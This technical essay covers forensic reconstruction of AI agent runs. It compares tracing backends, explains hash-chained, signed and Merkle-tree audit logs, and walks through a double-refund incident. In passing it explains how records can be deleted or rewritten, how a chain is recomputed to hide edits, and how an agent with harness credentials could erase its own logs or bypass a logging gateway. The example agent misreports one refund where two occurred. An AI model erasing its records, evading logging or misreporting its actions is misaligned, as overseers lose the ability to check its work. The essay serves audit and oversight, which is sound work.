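Before expanding the turn, a reviewer can see that the agent made two tool calls, although its final message mentions only one refund. Phoenix's list of traces and Langfuse's error filter would not show this discrepancy without a search. A coloured strip beside the messages marks the failed call in red and context compactions in grey. If the harness reports its compactions, the reviewer can see where the model may have lost its instructions.

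Weave's agent overview is less likely to reveal the problem. Each agent's card shows an error rate, the percentage of runs that returned an error, and the refund run as a whole did not return one. A separate Spans tab lists individual operations. Filtering it for `execute_tool` would show both refunds, with `timeout` in the error column for the first.

### The three backends compared

| | Phoenix | Langfuse | Weave |
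|---|---|---|---|
| How a tool call gets in | OpenInference instrumentation, or a span the developer writes | OpenTelemetry, or older Langfuse libraries | `@weave.op`, Weave's agent functions, or OpenTelemetry |
| Name for it | `TOOL` span | Observation | Call, or `execute_tool` span |
| Storage | SQLite file or PostgreSQL | ClickHouse, on Langfuse's cloud or the customer's servers | W&B's cloud, or a dedicated or self-managed installation |
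| Where a reviewer finds it | Tree of a single trace | Filtered table of observations | Conversation page or Spans tab |
| What one deletion removes | A trace and its spans | One trace, a batch, or every trace that matches a filter | A call and its children; up to 1,000 calls per request |
| Automatic deletion | None by default; weekly once someone sets a limit | None by default; nightly once someone sets a limit of 3 days or more | W&B's deletion page describes only deletion on request |

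When content capture is on but the trace has no spans from the payment service, each of these displays shows a single confirmed refund of 40 euros. A better interface makes the retry easier to spot, but only the ledger shows 80 euros.

### What "immutable" covers

Langfuse and W&B both describe their records as mostly immutable, meaning that the software doesn't rewrite a finished record. Langfuse still allows small updates such as bookmarking or publishing a trace. W&B's *Update and delete Calls* lists three things users can do to a call: change its display name, add feedback and delete it. Deletion is far more serious than a misleading display name, which could make a refund easy to overlook in a list.

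In Weave, deleting a call also deletes its children but leaves the rest of the run in place. Suppose the harness recorded its model calls and both refunds as ordinary Weave calls, and someone deletes only the first refund. The record now shows one refund, which matches the agent's claim. A careful reviewer could still catch the deletion, because the next model call's inputs include the first request and its timeout, and because two model calls requested a refund but only one refund call remains. To hide the retry completely, someone would have to delete the later model calls too, which would leave a bigger gap.

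Langfuse deletes whole traces, including their observations. Langfuse's *Data Deletion* describes how a user can filter the list of traces and delete every match. According to Langfuse, a program can also delete every trace in a session through the API. A reviewer would then find no inconsistency from the double refund, because the whole run would be gone, just as if a sampler had discarded it. Langfuse usually removes the data within 15 minutes but sends no confirmation, so a user has to query the data again to be sure.

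Phoenix also seems to delete traces permanently. According to an answer on Arize's community forum, deleting a trace in the interface removes it and its spans from the database instead of marking them as deleted. The answer is weak evidence because it appears to come from a support bot, though it cites Phoenix's own test code.

Retention settings can delete far more than any of these actions, even when nobody intends harm. Langfuse's *Data Retention* explains that on the Pro and Enterprise plans, a project's owners and administrators can limit how long Langfuse keeps data, with a minimum of 3 days. Each night, Langfuse permanently deletes everything older than the limit. With a 3-day limit, the trace of the double refund would be gone by the time a customer complained a week later. Langfuse applies the limit to each observation's own start time, so a run that crosses the cut-off can lose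 its first tool calls a night before its last ones.

Langfuse's cloud plans separately limit how far back users can look, from 30 days on Hobby to 3 years on Pro and Enterprise. This limit hides older data without deleting it, so an investigator who can't find a trace should check whether it is gone or only hidden.

Phoenix keeps everything unless someone sets a maximum age. According to a copy of Phoenix's documentation hosted by Glama, individual projects can override the default policy, and the cleanup runs weekly unless someone changes the schedule. With a 30-day limit, a trace could therefore remain for up to 37 days.

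A company that runs its own backend also controls its database. ClickHouse can update rows, and Langfuse uses this feature for bookmarks. Langfuse's code doesn't change observations, but an administrator who connects directly to the database can. If Phoenix stores everything in one SQLite file, anyone with write access to the file can change or delete it, possibly including an agent with a shell tool on the same machine.

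An agent may have the key it needs to delete its own records. W&B's Python example for deleting calls starts with the same `weave.init()` that a program uses to start tracing. If an agent can run code with the harness's credentials, it can probably delete the calls the harness has just sent. METR found no agent that had effectively erased its logs among its 44 incidents, so this is more a design flaw than a common event. A company can reduce the risk by having the harness send its spans to a collector that holds the key, as W&B's collector example does. The agent then can't delete anything without access to the collector, unless the key is also elsewhere on its machine.

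### Audit logs of what people did

Langfuse also has an audit log. Langfuse's *Audit Logs* describes it as a record of what users and API keys did within Langfuse, such as creating a key, changing a colleague's role, editing a prompt or deleting a trace. Tool calls aren't on its list of recorded events, so a search for order 1042 would find nothing, even if the agent had refunded it. W&B's audit log for enterprise customers likewise covers user activity on its platform.

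If someone deleted the trace of the double refund from Langfuse, the audit log should still show when this happened, which user or key was responsible, and the user's role at the time. Retention settings don't delete audit entries, so this one would remain after the project's other traces had expired. For updates, Langfuse records the complete state before and after the change. For deletions, it doesn't guarantee that the entry preserves the contents of the deleted trace.

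When a program deletes a trace, the log identifies the API key it used. If the harness and three developers share that key, the entry can't show which of them was responsible.

The audit log can also help explain the agent's behaviour, because it records changes to the prompts that teams keep in Langfuse. If someone removed an instruction to look up an order before retrying a refund, an investigator could find the old wording and the time of the change.

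This log is available only on the Enterprise plan and in the self-hosted Enterprise edition. On the Hobby, Core and Pro plans, someone can delete a trace without leaving the customer any record of who did it. Langfuse also calls the audit entries immutable, but its description of the log mentions no tamper evidence that would let a customer check this.

Once an incident is discovered, the first job is to save the trace before the next cleanup deletes it. Adding it to a Langfuse dataset saves a copy of the selected input, output and metadata. The copy remains after the original trace is deleted, but it lacks the timings and the other observations, and users can edit it, unlike the original. A scheduled export to the company's own storage is better because it includes traces and observations in full. Self-hosted installations may also have old versions of deleted files. If the storage service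 keeps such versions, they remain after Langfuse deletes the files, until someone removes them separately.

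## What an append-only log guarantees

Companies may call a log "append-only" or "immutable" because the software has no edit button, or because the storage refuses changes even from an administrator. No kind of storage can recover an action that nobody logged. An outsider who receives a copy of either kind of log may also have no way to tell whether it matches the original.

### Four properties

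An investigator should ask about four properties separately:

- *Append-only by permission*: the software lets people and programs add entries, but not change or remove them.
- *Write-once*: the storage itself refuses to change or remove an entry, whoever asks, until a set date.
- *Tamper-evident*: someone who checks the log can detect a later change.
- *Complete*: every action that the log is supposed to cover has an entry.

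None of these guarantees the next. An administrator can often give themselves edit access, alter an entry, and then remove that access. Langfuse's software, for example, doesn't rewrite finished observations, but whoever runs the database can still change them.

Write-once storage prevents that. Cloud storage services offer it as a retention lock or a legal hold. But outsiders rarely read the storage directly. The company exports a copy for them, and they can't tell from the copy whether it matches the original. The company could also write an edited log to a second write-once store and export that one, and both stores would be working as designed.

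Tamper evidence applies only to entries that exist. If an agent made a refund and nobody logged it, the log will still pass every check.

A log can also have a later property without the earlier ones. A tamper-evident log can be an ordinary text file that anyone can edit, as long as the edits can be detected. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection, from no protection up to signed entries. These levels measure only resistance to alteration, so a log at the top level can still be missing half of the agent's actions.

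### The hash chain

Most tamper-evident logs use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, the most common choice for agent logs, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

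A separate fingerprint for each entry isn't enough, because someone could delete an entry together with its fingerprint and the rest would still check out. A hash chain prevents this by feeding each fingerprint into the next:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as 64 zeros. Since h(1) goes into h(2) and h(2) goes into h(3), each fingerprint depends on all the entries so far and on their order.

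The inputs to H need an unambiguous format. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, originally joined the fields of an entry with colons. An action `pay` with the tool `card:refund` and an action `pay:card` with the tool `refund` would both become `pay:card:refund`, so the two entries could have the same fingerprint. The current version writes the fields as JSON, in alphabetical order and without spaces.

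Suppose the log of the double refund has one entry before each call and one after it. The four-digit fingerprints below are illustrations, not real SHA-256 values.

```
    Time         Entry                                        Fingerprint
1   10:00:02.0   intent    call_1   refund 40 EUR, order 1042   4b1c
2   10:00:32.0   outcome   call_1   timeout                     e07a
3   10:00:33.9   intent    call_2   refund 40 EUR, order 1042   93d5
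4   10:00:35.1   outcome   call_2   refunded 40 EUR             1f68
```

Suppose someone later changes "timeout" in entry 2 to "declined", which makes the retry look harmless. An auditor recomputes the chain from h(0). Entry 1 gives the expected hash, 4b1c, but the altered entry 2 gives, say, 7d90 instead of e07a, so the check fails there.

The forger could replace e07a with 7d90, but then the check would fail at entry 3, because 7d90 and entry 3 do not give 93d5. Correcting entry 3's hash moves the failure to entry 4. Once the forger corrects that too, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in, say, c2e3 instead of 1f68. Only someone who kept a copy of 1f68 will notice the change.

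Log formats differ in where verification fails after a record is changed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which each record contains the fingerprint of the previous record but not its own. A change to record 2 would therefore show up at record 3, and a change to the last record would go undetected unless that record was signed. After a crash, the last record is often the one investigators need most.

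### What a valid chain can hide

Deleting entries from the end of the log leaves a valid chain. Without entries 3 and 4, the log of the double refund shows a single attempt that timed out, and both remaining fingerprints are still correct.

Whoever holds the log can also rewrite it from the beginning. They could delete entries 1 and 2 and recompute the fingerprints of the other two. The new log would show one successful refund, which is what the agent told the customer. This requires no secret key. Sharif estimates that putting a record into standard form and hashing it takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that rate, the operator of an agent that produces 10,000 records a day could rebuild a year's chain of 3.65 million records in about seven minutes.

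An append-only log also doesn't show actions that were never recorded. If a script issues 100 refunds and the recorder logs only the shell command that ran it, the refunds can be missing from a valid chain, just as they can from a trace.

The documentation for *halo-record*, an open-source Python package that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions, warns that an operator can remove a bad day's records and recompute the chain, or leave an action out of the log from the start. But it also claims that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. That claim is too strong, because an operator who can recompute the chain after a deletion can do the same after an edit. Without a copy of a fingerprint kept outside the operator's control, checking the chain can reveal accidental damage and careless edits, but not tampering by a determined operator.

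### Signatures and anchors

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the recorder signs every entry, an intruder who can write to the log file but doesn't have the key can't alter an entry or add a false one. The intruder can still cut entries from the end, because the remaining signatures stay valid. To prevent that, the recorder also has to sign the number of entries. The operator has the key, so they can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

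An intruder who takes over the recording machine may get the key as well. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a remedy for this in the late 1990s. In their scheme, the machine uses a secret key to authenticate an entry, derives the next key from it with a hash function, and then destroys the old key. In simplified form:

A(i + 1) = H(A(i))

Each entry's key is a hash of the previous key, and the hash can't be reversed in practice. An intruder who finds A(500), the key for entry 500, can therefore forge that entry and everything after it, but not the 499 entries before it. A trusted second machine holds the first key and can derive all the others to check the log. This would help if an agent took control of its harness halfway through a run, since the record of the events leading up to the takeover would survive. It doesn't help against an operator who was dishonest from the start and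 secretly kept the first key.

An *anchor* helps detect tampering by the operator. After entry 4, the recorder sends the number of entries and the latest fingerprint (4 and 1f68) to a party that the operator doesn't control. If the operator later rewrites the log, its fourth fingerprint will no longer be 1f68. If the operator cuts entries from the end, the log will be too short. The outside party learns nothing about the entries themselves. In *halo-record* this party is called the *witness*, and according to the documentation, an operator who wants to convince a customer needs a witness that the customer has reason to trust.

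An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the recorder sends one every hour on the hour, the operator has until 11:00 to remove the record of a refund that the agent made just after 10:00. Anchoring more often shortens this window, but each anchor takes time. Sharif puts the time for a request to an outside time-stamping service at roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends grouping records into batches.

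A time-stamping service signs a fingerprint and the current time, which makes backdating difficult. If the operator rewrote the refund log two months later, the new timestamps would be two months late. But the operator usually stores the signed timestamps, and the service may keep no list of what it signed. Someone could then delete the last entries and their timestamps without a trace. A timestamp works as an anchor only if a copy is kept where the operator can't delete it.

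### Merkle trees

Checking one entry of a hash chain against an anchor requires every entry between the two, so a customer verifying one refund would have to download a great deal of other people's data. With a Merkle tree, the customer would need only a handful of hashes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a tree of this kind for tamper-evident logs in 2009.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The IETF published its first specification, RFC 6962, in 2013 and later replaced it with RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. RFC 9162 describes its tree design as essentially Crosby and Wallach's, except in how it handles trees that aren't full. The document's status is "Experimental", but its method would work for any data, including an agent's actions.

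The tree combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left. For a single entry d, the tree hash is

MTH({d}) = H(0x00 ‖ d)

and for a list D of n entries it is

MTH(D) = H(0x01 ‖ MTH(first k entries) ‖ MTH(remaining entries))

where ‖ joins two values and k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of fingerprints as an entry. For the log of the double refund, k is 2:

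```
              root
            /      \
           p        q
          / \      / \
         a   b    c   d
         |   |    |   |
Entry    1   2    3   4
```

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log, and a customer can check it without seeing any other entry. Suppose the customer has a copy of entry 3 and the root from an outside party. The operator supplies d and p. The customer computes c from entry 3, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q. If the result matches the root from the outside party, entry 3 is in the log.

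The proof needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree, or at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ for n entries. For a million entries, that is at most 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries adds only one more fingerprint.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose an auditor noted the root, H(0x01 ‖ p ‖ c), when the log had three entries. After the fourth entry arrives, the operator supplies c, d and p. The auditor computes the old root from p and c, and the new root from p, c and d. If both match, the first three entries haven't changed. If the operator had altered entry 1, p would be different, and no single value of p would produce both roots. A consistency proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21, or 672 bytes.

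Neither kind of proof can show that an entry is absent from the log. An inclusion proof can confirm that `call_2` is there, but to rule out a third refund, someone has to read the whole log. In Certificate Transparency, website owners can do this by regularly fetching all new entries and looking for certificates they didn't expect.

An operator can also keep two logs. It could show the customer a log with one refund and the auditor a log with two, and each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The customer and the auditor could discover the discrepancy by comparing their roots for the same number of entries, but only if someone arranges the comparison.

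Certificate Transparency gives browsers a way to reject unlogged certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse any certificate without one. A payment service could likewise reject any refund request without a signed receipt for its log entry, so an agent that skipped the log could not issue a refund. This works only if the payment service enforces the rule and accepts each receipt only once.

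### Who writes the entries

A hash chain can be intact even if its entries are false. Stone concedes that an agent controlling its own logging can build a "fraudulent but internally consistent hash chain from the start", and recommends a separate trusted process, a hardware security module or an outside logging service.

An agent with a shell tool that runs under the same user account as the recorder may be able to stop the recorder, edit the log file or read the signing key. The recorder should run under another account, preferably on another machine, and accept only new entries from the agent's side.

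The agent's actions also have to pass through the recorder. For example, a gateway can hold the payment credentials and log each refund request before forwarding it. If the agent has its own copy of the credentials, or finds one in a configuration file, it can bypass the gateway and the log.

Sharif's draft defines five levels of trust. At the lowest two, an agent may write its own records. From the third level up, an independent component, such as a gateway, should write them and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is reasonable if the concern is tampering by the agent, but the company that runs the agent usually runs the gateway too, and it may have a strong incentive to alter records in a dispute over a refund. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a similar proposal, the platform that operates the log signs the entries. This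 also stops an agent from forging its own record, but the platform can still forge it.

An appendix to Sharif's draft suggests a better arrangement with two copies of the log. The company that runs the agent keeps a searchable copy for everyday use, while a compliance team or an outside auditor keeps an append-only copy. Someone compares the two hourly or daily and treats any difference as a sign of tampering or data loss. An outside auditor is the safer choice because the compliance team probably works for the same company.

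### Intent before execution, outcome after it

The refund log has two entries for each call because a single entry after the call would miss the calls that never finish. The recorder writes the intent, waits for storage to confirm the write, lets the harness run the tool, and then writes the outcome. If the tool ran before the confirmation arrived, a crash could destroy the intent entry after the money had moved.

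When the harness crashed at 10:00:20 in the earlier example, the trace lost its record of the first refund, although the payment service still paid it. This log would still have entry 1, with no outcome after it, so an investigator could see what the harness was about to do and that the result was unknown. After a restart, the harness could search the log for intents without outcomes and look up each one at the payment service before retrying anything.

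| Intent entry | Outcome entry | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | The tool reported success |
| Yes | Timeout | The action may or may not have taken effect |
| Yes | Refused | A policy or a person blocked the call |
| Yes | None | The call was still running, or something interrupted it |
| No | Any | The recorder didn't follow the rule, or someone removed the intent |
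| No | None | Nobody made the call, or the call bypassed the recorder |

The August revision of Sharif's draft requires a record before any action that moves money or changes an outside system, though only for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The first version, from March 2026, had no such rule, so a company could follow that version fully and still have no evidence that it had checked anything before the agent acted.

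Each record in the revised format has a field that labels it as written before, during or after the action. The chain fixes the order of the entries, but it can't show that the recorder wrote entry 1 before the refund happened. In the draft's own example, one "pre-execution" record includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call was over. An outside timestamp is better evidence. If a time-stamping service signed the intent at 10:00:02 and the ledger dates the payment 10:00:32, the intent was recorded before the payment.

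Two other details of the draft could mislead a reader. In a record written before execution, the outcome "success" means that the action was allowed, not that it worked. The draft also says that if a session ends in a crash, monitoring software should add a closing record with the outcome "failure". In the crash described above, the session would be marked "failure" even though the customer got the money.

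### The current proposals

Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) and AIVS (Stone) are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. Neither is a standard, although AIVS stands for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard. The IETF's tracker lists both as individual documents, which means that no IETF group has adopted them, and every draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The latest version of Agent Audit Trail is dated 19 August 2026, and the latest AIVS 4 September. W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, treats AIVS as a starting point for discussion. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, covers agents that hand work to one another.

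| | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS | halo-record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a tool call | Fingerprint only | Readable text, minus passwords and keys | Fingerprint and redacted summary |
| What the chain protects | Every field, except in the last record | Seven fields, which exclude arguments, results and errors | Every field |
| Entry before execution | Required for some actions in high-risk systems | No, one row per action | No, one record per action |
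| Outside anchor | Optional | Not included | Optional witness |

Agent Audit Trail records the agent and its version, the session, the tool, the outcome and the trust level. It replaces the arguments with a fingerprint to protect personal data. For the double refund, an investigator would see two calls to the same tool with identical fingerprints, and could conclude that the arguments were the same without knowing what they were. To find out which order was refunded and for how much, the investigator needs the original arguments from another system, and can hash them to check that they match the fingerprints. This design is sensible because it makes changes to the other system's copy detectable. If that copy is gone, though, the investigator can only guess the arguments and check the guess against the fingerprint. The draft also lets an operator replace a record with a placeholder when the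 law requires the erasure of personal data.

AIVS packs a session's log, a signature, the public key and a checking script into one file that a company can email to a customer. The log includes each call's arguments, results and errors as readable text, but Stone leaves all three out of the fingerprint so that software can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. Someone could therefore change the 40 euros in the first refund to 4, or delete the timeout error, and the chain would still be valid. The checking script's sample output, "intact and unmodified", would then be wrong. The draft also claims to give cryptographic proof of what JavaScript an agent ran, but the code and its hash are both unprotected arguments. Including a hash of the arguments in the fingerprint, as Agent Audit Trail does, would fix this.

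The signature check also has a gap. The signature covers a fingerprint of the whole session, but the draft's checking steps read that fingerprint from the signature file and never recompute it from the log. With only those steps, someone could swap in a different log with a valid chain, keep the old signature, and pass both checks. A careful programmer would add the missing comparison. The customer should also use a checking script from elsewhere, because the script in the file and the public key both come from the company under examination.

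Stone lists "completeness" among the things AIVS proves, but defines it as no insertions into the chain or deletions from it, which is tamper evidence rather than completeness. Elsewhere in the draft, Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain.

The vendor can edit a *halo-record* log, and an edit can go undetected without a witness, although the package's documentation describes the log as an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit". The package's demonstration invites users to delete a line from a log and see the report flag the deletion. Deleting a line from the middle would break the chain, but only the witness's count would reveal that the last line was missing.

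The package can wrap an agent directly or import records from other sources, including OpenTelemetry spans and gateway logs, and it labels each record with its source. The chain omits spans that sampling discarded, and if someone edited a span before it was imported, the chain stores the edited version. The package's Claude Code hook runs after each tool call, so a call interrupted by a crash would leave no record.

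Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He plans to fund the project by running a paid witness service. If the vendors pay for it, their customers will have to decide how independent the witness is, much as they already do with a company's auditors.

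## How to reconstruct a run from several records

An investigator who has a transcript, a trace, an audit log and a payment ledger still has to turn them into one account. The work has eight steps:

1. *Fix the question and the time window.* "What went wrong?" is too vague. "How much money left the account for order 1042, and which calls sent it?" is specific enough to show which records matter. The window should run well past the agent's last message, because effects can arrive late.
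2. *Preserve the records.* Stop automatic deletion, copy each record in full, note who copied it and when, and hash the copies.
3. *Collect all four kinds of record*, including the sessions of subagents and scheduled jobs. Search the ledger by order number as well as by the agent's identifiers, or the search will miss payments that the agent's side never logged.
4. *Join the records* by tool-call identifier, trace identifier and request identifier.
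5. *Order the events* by cause first and by clock second.
6. *Mark each action* as requested, executed, effective or reported.
7. *List the contradictions and gaps.*
8. *State a confidence for each claim*, with the records that support it.

Investigators consider the agent's motive last, if at all. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, likewise has a phase for establishing what the agent did and when, before anyone tries to explain it. The study also shows why investigators need to collect the records carefully. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs in separate session files, and a subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the user. Someone who read only that transcript could blame a person for a request that the main agent made.

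### The double refund in one table

For the double refund, the window runs from the customer's message to the end of the day so that it would include any later reversal. The trace was recorded with content capture off, and the ledger stores only an order number, an amount and a time.

| Event | Transcript | Trace | Audit log | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First refund requested | `call_1`: order 1042, 40 euros | `61c2` ends 10:00:01.9 | | |
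| First refund executed | | `b07e` starts 10:00:02.0 | Entry 1: intent, 10:00:02.0 | |
| Harness stops waiting | Timeout error | `b07e` ends 10:00:32.0, Error | Entry 2: timeout, 10:00:32.0 | |
| First refund effective | | | | 40 euros, order 1042, 10:00:32.6 |
| Second refund requested | `call_2`: order 1042, 40 euros | `8d15` ends 10:00:33.8 | | |
| Second refund executed | | `e4a8` starts 10:00:33.9 | Entry 3: intent, 10:00:33.9 | |
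| Second refund effective | | | | 40 euros, order 1042, 10:00:34.9 |
| Result returned | Refunded 40 euros | `e4a8` ends 10:00:35.1 | Entry 4: refunded 40 euros, 10:00:35.1 | |
| One refund reported | Message to the customer | `29bf` ends 10:00:36.8 | | |

Only the ledger has an entry for the first payment. It shows that the 40 euros left the account before `call_2` began, so that call can't have made the payment. It came from `call_1` or from somebody outside the run, such as an employee who happened to issue the same refund by hand at that moment.

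Most of the order in the table can be worked out without clocks. The model can't have received a timeout before the harness ran the call, and it can't have reported a result before receiving it. But the payment service's answer never arrived, so no message connects the first payment to the second request. Working out their order requires comparing two companies' clocks, which in this example agree to within 0.1 second.

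The order of events matters when judging what the agent should have done. If it had looked up order 1042 instead of retrying, it would have found the refund payment, but with only about a second to spare. If the payment service had been two seconds slower, the lookup would have shown no refund, and retrying would still have looked reasonable.

The agent's report contradicts the ledger, but the timeout is consistent with it. None of the four records shows whose credentials the refund tool used or whether anyone approved the refunds.

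Nian and colleagues propose two measures of such gaps. *Action Coverage Rate* measures whether the relevant actions appear in the record, and *Record Fidelity* measures whether the record keeps enough fields to reconstruct them. This trace includes both refund calls but not their amounts, so it would score well on coverage but badly on fidelity.

The investigator can now assign a confidence level to each claim. In the table below, "high" means a record made where the event happened supports the claim and nothing contradicts it. "Moderate" means the claim also needs an inference.

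| Claim | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two payments, 80 euros in total, left the account for order 1042 | High | Ledger |
| The model requested two refunds | High | Transcript |
| The agent told the customer it had made one refund | High | Transcript, and the customer's copy of the message |
| The timed-out call made the first payment | Moderate | Order, amount and time match, but no identifier does |
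| The agent took the timeout for a failed payment | Moderate | It retried at once, without a lookup |
| Someone approved the second refund | Unknown | No record has a field for it |

### Identifiers that join records

The identifier `call_1` joins the transcript, the trace and the audit log, and the trace identifier joins the spans to one another. The ledger has neither identifier, so its join to the other records is weaker. A match between a ledger entry and the run may well be correct, but it is a guess rather than a finding.

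Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how models handle a missing link. They took 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. For each, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out which earlier records the agent had cited as the source of a value, such as an account number. The agents cited records by short labels like `in-3`. If *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* the table that matches labels to records, the answer is

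H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

In 28 of the cases, nobody can work this out without *m*, so the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. With the table withheld, Sonnet gave that answer in 2 cases and made an unsupported claim in the other 26. Twenty-two of those claims happened to be correct, so scoring only correctness would have rewarded guessing. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of them correct.

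With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table. An investigator should therefore use a script to join the records and leave missing links unfilled. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so their study doesn't show how often real logs lack one.

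Identifiers can also help find missing records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that its linked records show an auditor precisely which ones are missing, but that can be true only of records that a surviving record refers to.

A *request identifier* would have made the join to the ledger reliable. The harness would give each attempt its own identifier, write it in the audit log's intent entry and send it with the refund, and the payment service would store it with the payment. The harness has to choose the identifier because, if the payment service assigned one and returned it in its response, the harness would never have received the identifier for `call_1`.

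An *idempotency key* would have prevented the second payment. The key identifies the intended refund rather than the attempt, so the harness sends the same key on every attempt. The payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with that key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The customer would have received 40 euros, and the agent's report of one refund would have been true.

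In the example, the model itself retried, so the second request had a new call identifier. If the harness had used call identifiers as keys, it would have sent two different keys, and the service would have paid twice. A key made from the order number and the amount would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate second refund of 40 euros on the same order. The harness can avoid both problems by using one key for each refund the company has decided to make, provided it can tell which decision a call belongs to.

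### Independent records

The transcript, the trace and the audit log all contain a timeout for `call_1`. That looks like three pieces of evidence, but if the harness supplied the outcome to all three, there is only one, because a single timer in the harness ran out. For a claim *C* and two records *A* and *B*, the odds that *C* is true are

odds(C | A, B) = odds(C) × P(A | C) / P(A | not C) × P(B | A, C) / P(B | A, not C)

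If the harness copies the same error into both records, for example because of a bug, *B* follows from *A* whether or not the claim is true. The last fraction is then 1, and *B* adds no evidence for the claim.

For the double refund, the possible records rank as follows, from the most independent of the agent to the least:

1. the customer's bank statement, which neither the agent's company nor the payment company writes
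2. the payment ledger and the payment service's own log of requests
3. the model provider's record of the model's outputs, which can confirm the requests but not the payments
4. an audit log from a gateway that the agent's company runs
5. the transcript, the trace and any other log that the harness writes
6. the agent's final message, and any file in which it described its own work

Independence isn't the same as usefulness. The bank statement is no help in finding out what the agent told the customer.

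A disagreement between two records from the same harness can be informative, even though agreement isn't. In the OpenClaw study, tool calls that appear in the logs but not in the session transcript count as a possible sign of tampering. Compaction or a lost file could also cause the mismatch without any tampering.

*AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for coding agents, gives an example of what an independent record adds. A bug in a program-repair agent prevented a code change from reaching the files, although the tool call returned a success message. The debugger kept its own record of file changes, so users could see that the files were unchanged.

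Developers notice this weakness. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents and found that traces often describe what the agent claims it did, without evidence that anyone can check.

### From what happened to why

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- *System factors* come from the way developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model.
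- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, meaning the task, the tools and the information available.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in the agent's behaviour, for example when it overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good plan wrongly. The term doesn't assume that a model thinks as a person does.

The double refund has a possible cause in each group. The harness sent no idempotency key, the refund tool didn't show whether a payment was still in progress, and the agent inferred too much from a timeout. I would add the idempotency key first, because it works whatever the model does.

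Investigators need different information for each group of factors. According to Ezell and colleagues, an activity log's reasoning traces, outputs and timestamps help with all three groups. Details of the tools, such as their versions, errors and access requirements, help mainly with contextual factors. For system factors, investigators also need documentation and a log of changes to the model and the harness, because the record of one run can't show what a developer changed earlier. Even the developer may struggle to identify which change caused a problem. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

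Users have some of the information, such as which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have secure access to the same model version and runtime environment. The framework is still an untested checklist, and its main worked case, EchoLeak, yielded only possible causes.

### Running the agent again

Repeating the customer's request would not show what happened the first time. On the live payment service, the agent could pay the customer a third time. In a test environment, the service would probably answer within 30 seconds, so the agent would never see a timeout and the run would look fine.

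The model may also behave differently when a run is replayed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the least random setting, because of rounding in the arithmetic and variation in the size of the batches in which the provider processes requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. For hosted models, the paper's tool reports how well the replayed actions match the recorded ones, without presenting the run as reproducible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier forensic work that treats this variation as a fundamental limit on reconstruction.

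*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies frozen data or set responses. Recorded responses alone aren't enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may make a call that it didn't make the first time. The experimenter needs a rule for handling such calls and has to reset any simulated accounts between attempts.

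*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, says, "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." Three of the recorder's five replay modes only read the saved record. A fourth reruns the recorded command but uses saved model and tool results instead of live ones. The fifth, still experimental, lets a user change a response and see what follows.

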